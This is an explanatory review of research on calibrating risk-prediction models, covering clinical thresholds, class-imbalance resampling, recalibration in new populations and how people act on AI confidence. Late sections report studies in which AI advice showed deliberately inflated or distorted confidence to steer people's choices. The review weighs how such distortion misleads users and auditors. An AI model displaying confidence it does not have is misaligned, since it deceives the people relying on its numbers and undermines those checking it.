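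Whether 206 is too many also depends on whether the threshold is right. In *A framework for quantifying net benefits of alternative prognostic models*, Rapsomaniki, White and colleagues (2011) point out that a model that overestimates risk can look better than a calibrated one if the official threshold is too high. For example, if treatment is worthwhile above 10% but guidelines say 20%, a model that doubles every risk will select exactly the right patients. The official threshold could plausibly be too high for statins, the drugs in their example, which they describe as fairly cheap with few reported side effects. Correcting the threshold is still the better remedy, because doubled risks would mislead anyone who used the model for another decision.

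Some patients need the probability itself. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of couples considering in vitro fertilization, who may want to know their chance of having a baby. A model that greatly overestimates this chance gives them false hope, even if it ranks couples accurately from least to most likely to have one. Recalibrating the model would fix this too.

### Resampling rare diseases

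Developers sometimes cause miscalibration themselves while trying to make a model detect more cases. If only a few patients have a disease, a model with a threshold of 0.5 may label almost everybody healthy. A common response is to balance the training data, and van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, tested three ways of doing so:

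- *undersampling* discards healthy patients at random;
- *oversampling* duplicates patients who have the disease;
- *SMOTE* creates artificial patients by interpolating between similar patients who have the disease.

Researchers trained logistic regressions to recognize ovarian cancer in 2,695 women with a tumour, 518 of whom had cancer, and tested them on another 674 women. *Sensitivity* is the share of cancers a model flags, and *specificity* is the share of benign tumours it doesn't flag.

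| Training data | Threshold | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 0.79–0.80 | 29–31% | 96% |
| Balanced | 0.5 | 0.79–0.80 | 69–75% | 74–78% |

Balancing the data more than doubled the sensitivity but left the AUC almost unchanged. Lowering the original model's threshold to 0.192, the share of cancers in the training data, had a similar effect on sensitivity and specificity.

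Balancing multiplies the model's odds by a fixed factor, as does any change in the share of positives. Here the factor is 2,177/518, or 4.2. In the tests, the balanced models' odds were between 3.7 and 4.5 times too high on average. With a factor of 4.2, a stated risk of 50% corresponds to a true risk of 19.2%, so resampling has the same effect as lowering the decision threshold from 50% to 19.2%.

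The inflated risks cause harm when someone takes them literally. A doctor who refers women for specialist surgery at a stated risk of 30% would refer some whose true risk is only about 9%. At thresholds of 30% and above, the balanced models had a negative net benefit, which means using them was worse than referring nobody.

Accuracy would also have been a poor guide here, because calling every tumour benign would have been 79% accurate while missing every cancer. The sensitivities and specificities imply that the original models were about 82% accurate and the balanced ones 73% to 77%.

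Van den Goorbergh and colleagues also ran simulations with 24 combinations of sample size, number of predictors and disease frequency. Balancing never raised the median AUC, and undersampling often lowered it by discarding data. When 1% of patients had the disease, the typical balanced model overstated the odds by a factor of 90 or more. Recalibration nearly always corrected the average risk, but it can't restore the information lost through undersampling.

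The model trained on the original data is at least as good in accuracy, ranking and calibration as the one trained on balanced data, so this case involves no trade-off between calibration and the other two. Lowering the threshold gives it the sensitivity that developers wanted. The study covers only logistic regression, so other types of model might gain more from balancing.

### Moving a model to a new population

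A model often needs recalibration when doctors use it somewhere new. Fortuin‐de Smidt, Wennberg and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Diabetes Risk Models Applied to the Prediction of Incident Dysglycaemia*, tested how well five diabetes models predicted dysglycaemia in 1,607 Ghanaians, 515 South Africans and 3,044 Swedes. Dysglycaemia includes diabetes and the raised blood sugar that often precedes it. Since it is more common than diabetes alone, the researchers expected the models to underestimate the risk.

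The table shows the Swedish results before recalibration. The third column divides the average predicted risk by the observed rate, so 1 is ideal.

| Model | AUC | Predicted / observed | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framingham, clinical | 0.61 | 1.78 | 0.268 |
| FINDRISK | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.262 |
| African Diabetes Risk Model | 0.59 | 0.04 | 0.266 |
| DESIR | 0.59 | 0.25 | 0.235 |
| Framingham, personal | 0.59 | 0.12 | 0.254 |

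The clinical Framingham model had the highest AUC but the worst Brier score. It overestimated risk by 78%, probably because most of the Swedes had no measurement of HDL cholesterol, one of its inputs. About 27.5% of the Swedes developed dysglycaemia, and predicting that risk for everyone would have given a Brier score of about 0.20, better than all five models.

Fortuin-de Smidt and colleagues then used Platt scaling to recalibrate each model to each population. This generally raised net benefit and left the decision curves of the five models largely overlapping. Choosing the model with the best original calibration would therefore have had very little advantage over recalibrating any of the others.

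They appear to have fitted and tested the corrections on the same people, so some of the improvement in calibration was guaranteed. The resulting bias in net benefit is probably small, because they fitted only two numbers and had hundreds of people in each group.

Recalibration couldn't make the models good at separating patients, however. In the South African group, the recalibrated models were better than treating everybody only when the threshold for treatment was about 30% or more. The researchers considered thresholds between 10% and 35% relevant, so over most of that range a clinic could do about as well without a model by offering everybody preventive advice.

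Recalibrating from the disease rate alone is also risky. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model for coronary artery disease, built on patients of whom 31% had the disease. Researchers tested it in Innsbruck, where 44% had it. The model's risk estimates there were much too high, and the odds needed dividing by almost 3 on average. The usual correction for a higher disease rate would have multiplied the odds by 1.7, raising the estimates further. Researchers could discover this only by using patients with known outcomes. They re-estimated all the model's coefficients, which improved its calibration.

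Even a correction based on outcomes can leave a model miscalibrated near the decision threshold. Mishra and colleagues prove that, among corrections that keep patients in the same order of risk, net benefit is highest when the model is calibrated at that threshold. They tested an American heart-risk model on 538 Black men, using a threshold of 7.5% for prescribing statins. The model predicted an average risk of 12.5%, but only 7.1% of the men developed heart disease or had a stroke.

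Ordinary recalibration hardly changed the net benefit, which went from 0.175 to 0.165 of what a perfect model would achieve. Recalibration that gave more weight to men with risks near the threshold raised it to 0.295. The data had fewer than 40 events, so the 95% confidence interval for that last figure is wide (0.01 to 0.58) and the size of the gain is very uncertain.

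## Does calibration help when a person makes the final decision?

The argument for calibration has so far assumed that the user acts whenever the stated probability passes a threshold. A doctor or loan officer can also ignore the model's advice or work out the answer alone, so the value of calibrated probabilities depends on how people use them.

### Accept the advice or do the task alone

*Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) studies a simple version of this choice. The model shows a label and its confidence, and the person either accepts the label or solves the task without help. A right decision adds 1 to the score, a wrong one subtracts β, and solving the task subtracts a further λ for time and effort. A person who solves the task is right with probability *a*.

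If the model's label has a chance *q* of being right, the team's expected utility for that case is

$$\begin{cases}(1+\beta)\,q-\beta & \text{if the person accepts}\\ (1+\beta)\,a-\beta-\lambda & \text{if the person solves}\end{cases}$$

Accepting is better if *q* is at least *a* − λ/(1 + β). In the main experiments people are always right (*a* = 1), β is 1 and λ is 0.5, so the threshold is 0.75. Accepting then earns 2*q* − 1 on average, and solving always earns 0.5.

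The second line of the formula doesn't contain *q*. The model's accuracy makes no difference on cases that the person solves, because nobody uses its answer there. A less accurate model can therefore be worth more, as in this invented comparison of two calibrated models on 1,000 cases:

| | Accepted cases | Solved cases | Accuracy | Team utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 600, right 90% of the time | 400, right 70% of the time | 82% | 680 |
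| Second model | 750, right 90% of the time | 250, right 50% of the time | 80% | 725 |

The second model makes more mistakes, but it leaves the person 150 fewer cases to handle. This trade-off may be unavoidable with a simple model, such as one that separates the classes with a straight line, because it can't fit every case well.

Bansal and colleagues optimise team utility, not calibration, and both models in the table are calibrated. Calibration matters here because the person compares the model's stated confidence with the threshold. In the 1,000-case example with Models A and B, raising the penalty for a mistake to 9 raises the threshold to 0.95. Model A's confidence is at least 0.97 for every case, so a user who trusts it accepts every answer and scores 938 − 62 × 9 = 380, compared with 500 for working without a model. Model B's user solves the 400 uncertain cases, accepts the rest and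 scores 680. Recalibrating Model A also raises its user's score to 680.

### Expected gains and actual losses

Bansal and colleagues compared classifiers trained on their formula with classifiers trained on log loss. They used two artificial datasets and four real ones, which covered credit lending, credit risk, reoffending and deaths in hospital. All the users were simulated and trusted the classifier's stated confidence completely. The table gives the results for linear models on the real data, with log loss first and their formula second.

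| Dataset | Accuracy | Expected utility | Actual payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit lending | 75.4% → 73.9% | 0.529 → 0.529 | 0.594 → 0.575 |
| Credit risk | 72.9% → 48.2% | 0.487 → 0.500 | 0.575 → 0.500 |
| Reoffending | 66.9% → 49.9% | 0.485 → 0.500 | 0.520 → 0.500 |
| Hospital deaths | 88.1% → 87.7% | 0.694 → 0.760 | 0.800 → 0.765 |

Expected utility rose on three of the four datasets, but the simulated teams' actual payoff fell on all four. On the credit risk dataset, the new model learned to give low confidence on every case, so the person made every decision and earned 0.5 per case. The same seems to have happened on the reoffending dataset.

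Bansal and colleagues attribute this to a familiar mismatch between what a model is trained on and what people measure afterwards. I think the cause is more specific. For an accepted case, their formula replaces *q* with the probability that the model assigned to the true class. Suppose a label is right 90% of the time and the model assigns it a probability of 0.9. Accepting it is worth 0.8 on average, but the formula gives 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.64. If the model assigned a probability of 1 instead, the formula would give 0.8, even though no decision would change. The formula therefore isn't a proper score, because it undervalues calibrated advice and rewards overconfidence, much as a right-or-wrong reward does for language models.

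They also searched exhaustively for the linear classifier with the best actual payoff, using two features from each dataset. On the real data, its payoff was at most 0.007 higher than that of the classifier trained with log loss. The most accurate model isn't necessarily the best teammate, but these experiments give little reason to expect a large gain from optimizing for teamwork instead.

Better evidence comes from real work, although it concerns the type of mistake rather than calibration. In *Comparing Zealous and Restrained AI Recommendations in a Real-World Human-AI Collaboration Task* (Xu, Lien and Höllerer, 2023), 78 professional annotators marked faces in videos for blurring. Some worked with an AI that suggested only high-confidence detections, and others with one that also suggested low-confidence ones. The two systems had similar F1 scores, but annotators using the second finished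 faster and missed fewer faces. Deleting a false detection takes two clicks, while adding a missed face can require drawing boxes in many frames.

### Two specialists and a simulated person

In *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026) drop the assumption that people trust the model completely. In their simulation, people keep their own answer when they feel confident. When they don't, they may follow the model, and are more likely to do so if it usually agrees with them on the cases they feel sure about.

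Researchers trained one specialist model to agree with people where people are confident and another to be right where people are not confident. An ensemble shows the advice of whichever specialist has the higher confidence. The test used photographs of everyday objects, which people recognise easily, and of dog breeds, which are harder to recognise. People alone were right 65.1% of the time.

| Model | Accuracy alone | Team accuracy |
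|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| Specialist in agreeing with people | 61.7% | 60.7% |
| Specialist in hard cases | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| Single model trained for the team | 65.0% | 70.9% |
| Ensemble of the two specialists | 82.6% | 75.1% |

Amin and colleagues report this as a gain of up to 9% from components that are individually less accurate than the ordinary model. The 9% is relative, and the absolute difference is 6 percentage points. The ensemble itself is by far the most accurate model in the table, and the simulated person makes its results worse. The single model trained for the team is a better example of giving up accuracy, because it is 5 points less accurate than the ordinary model but its team is 1.8 points more accurate.

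Choosing between the ensemble's two specialists by their confidence works nearly as well as knowing the person's own confidence, but the proof requires both specialists to be approximately calibrated. If one were overconfident, the ensemble would choose it for cases that should have gone to the other.

### Showing more confidence than the model has

People often follow advice too little. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered 37.0% of questions correctly on their own. After seeing answers from an AI that the researchers described as about 76% accurate, they reached only 49.8%. Explanations then made them more confident but no more accurate.

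If people discount advice, exaggerating its confidence might correct for that. *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) tested this on four two-choice tasks: dating paintings, recognising cities, detecting sarcasm and guessing incomes from census data. Participants answered, saw the advice with its confidence, and could then change their answer. The "AI" advice was the average answer of earlier participants and was roughly calibrated (ECE 0.074).

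Vodrahalli and colleagues fitted a model of how people respond to advice and found that participants changed their answers only about half of the time. They used this model to choose how much to inflate the displayed confidence. Their formula raises the log-odds of the recommended label but never changes the label. For example, adding 1 to the log-odds raises a confidence of 0.70 to 0.86, and nobody sees a value below 0.73.

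With 50 new participants per task, the inflated display improved final accuracy in nearly all tasks. In a British follow-up, it raised accuracy more than the original display did, by 8.5 points for paintings and 1.7 points for cities.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), by contrast, found in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* that calibration helped. Their 126 participants identified cities with help from an AI that was always 70% accurate but showed an average confidence of 60%, 70% or 80%. Participants' accuracy rose by 11.9 points when the AI's average confidence matched its accuracy, compared with 6.5 points when it was underconfident and 7.2 when it was overconfident. Overconfidence made people follow more wrong advice, and underconfidence made them reject more correct advice. *Beyond Predictions* (2025) also found that people were more likely to follow an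 AI's wrong advice if it was overconfident.

The gap in skill between the adviser and the person may explain the disagreement. In the painting task, the advice was 90% accurate and participants alone were 64% accurate, so almost anything that made them follow it more would have helped. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the AI was right 70% of the time and participants about 65%, so they had little to gain from following it more often and more to gain from knowing when to follow it.

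### Correcting for how people read probabilities

Inflating every confidence is a crude correction. *Prospect theory*, a psychological account of how people make risky choices, suggests a more specific one. It holds that people treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller:

$$w(p)=\frac{p^\gamma}{\bigl(p^\gamma+(1-p)^\gamma\bigr)^{1/\gamma}}$$

With γ at 0.71, as fitted to Americans, people perceive a stated 90% as 79% and a stated 10% as 17%. A display should therefore show 90% to make people perceive 79%.

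*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) tested this correction with 150 people who decided whether to cancel an outdoor activity because of rain and 175 who decided whether to approve loans. Each person saw 20 cases from one of five systems: a neural network, the same network after isotonic regression, each of these with the prospect-theory correction, and a control with random outcomes. Isotonic regression cut the ECE from 8.9% to 0.8% for rain and from 6.4% to 0.6% for loans, and accuracy hardly changed.

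Participants said they trusted the control least, and their reported trust in the other systems did not differ significantly. But they followed the predictions most closely when the network had both calibration and the correction. Calibration alone made almost no difference.

Nizri and colleagues measured how strongly people's actions correlated with the predictions, not whether the decisions were good. Correlation is also a poor test of calibration. If a model overstates every probability by 10 points, subtracting those 10 points leaves the correlation between the stated probabilities and any given set of actions unchanged. The results show that the correction influences people's actions, but don't establish whether it improves their decisions.

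### When the person knows something the model doesn't

A person who reads every probability correctly can still have trouble combining it with their own knowledge. In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) prove that a reasonable user, meaning one who never becomes less willing to act when the model's confidence or their own goes up, can be unable to make the best decisions even when the model's confidence is perfectly calibrated.

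In the invented example below, a doctor sees 400 patients, 100 in each cell, and treatment is worthwhile if the chance of benefit is above 50%.

| Share who benefit | Model states 40% | Model states 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor is doubtful | 10% | 75% |
| Doctor is hopeful | 70% | 45% |

The model is calibrated because the benefit rates in its two columns average 40% and 60%, as it predicted. The doctor's judgement is also sound, since patients the doctor is hopeful about benefit more often overall. But the best policy is to treat patients when exactly one of the two is optimistic, perhaps because the same symptom misleads both when they agree. A reasonable doctor who treats those patients will also treat the ones in the bottom right cell, where both are optimistic.

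The remedy is *multicalibration*, which here means calibration within each level of the doctor's confidence. The model would state 10% or 75% when the doctor is doubtful and 70% or 45% when the doctor is hopeful. This is stricter than ordinary calibration, and it requires asking for the doctor's opinion first.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, tested the theory on 703 people who guessed the colour of a card drawn from a partly visible pile. Three groups had the same perfectly calibrated AI, but the researchers showed them different cards to vary how well their own confidence fitted with the AI's. When their first guess wasn't the best one, people in the two groups with the better fit switched to the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often than those in the group with the worst fit. Multicalibration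 helped that group by only about 2 points.

A good fit should also make a model easier to learn to use. A person with four levels of confidence then needs to learn only four cut-offs on the model's display, one for each level. Without a good fit, a person using a display with 100 values may have to learn 400 combinations separately. Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, prove that a good fit lowers the regret a learner accumulates.

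### Can people recalibrate a model in their heads?

There would be less reason to give up accuracy for calibration if users learned to correct a model's confidence themselves. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, asked 200 people to judge from an AI's stated confidence whether its answer was right, and told them after each of 50 trials whether it was. With an overconfident AI, the best rule was to trust only answers with a stated confidence above 75%. Participants' accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten trials to 87% in the last ten, about the same as with an AI whose best cut-off was 50%. When higher confidence meant a lower chance of being right, 44% of participants never learned to use the AI's confidence.

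The task was easier than most real ones. The AI's confidence differed so much between right and wrong answers that a perfect cut-off would have given 97% accuracy. Feedback was also immediate, whereas a doctor may wait months to learn whether a diagnosis was right. In Li and colleagues' first experiment, which gave no feedback, only about a quarter of the people with an overconfident AI noticed that it was overconfident. Calibration is therefore most valuable where users rarely find out whether the advice was right.

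People can also learn the wrong level of confidence from a calibrated model. In *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged whether images of white blood cells showed signs of cancer, then practised with a model that was 94% accurate. One group saw the model's original, underconfident probabilities, another saw recalibrated ones, and a third saw only labels. When participants later worked alone, accuracy had risen by about 3 to 4 points in every group, but only the group that had seen the underconfident probabilities was better calibrated. The confidence appropriate for a model that is right 94% of the time is too high for a novice who is right 70% of the time.

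### The price of changing the numbers on purpose

The guarantee that users won't regret acting on calibrated probabilities applies to software that uses a fixed threshold. It applies to people only to the extent that they treat 80% as 80% and know nothing useful that the model doesn't. This weakens the case for giving up accuracy to get calibration, but it isn't a good argument for miscalibration, because the right distortion depends on the user. Vodrahalli and colleagues' participants needed more confident advice, while the novices learned most from less confident advice.

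A distortion that suits one group can harm another. Suppose a display shows 0.86 when the true probability is 0.70. A second hospital that acts at 0.80 would treat patients it should leave alone. An auditor who compared the displayed numbers with outcomes would find the model overconfident, but couldn't tell from those numbers whether the distortion was deliberate. Developers can limit this damage by storing the calibrated probabilities and adjusting only what a particular group of users sees.

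The people looking at the display would still be misled, and telling them so may remove the benefit. In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told participants whether their AI was overconfident or underconfident and gave them feedback during practice. Most recognised the miscalibration, but they also lost trust in the AI's answers, which were as accurate as before. Their accuracy rose by 8.0 points with the overconfident AI and 7.0 with the underconfident one, compared with 12.5 when confidence matched accuracy. Vodrahalli and colleagues accept that their method can mislead users and say it isn't yet suitable for practical use.
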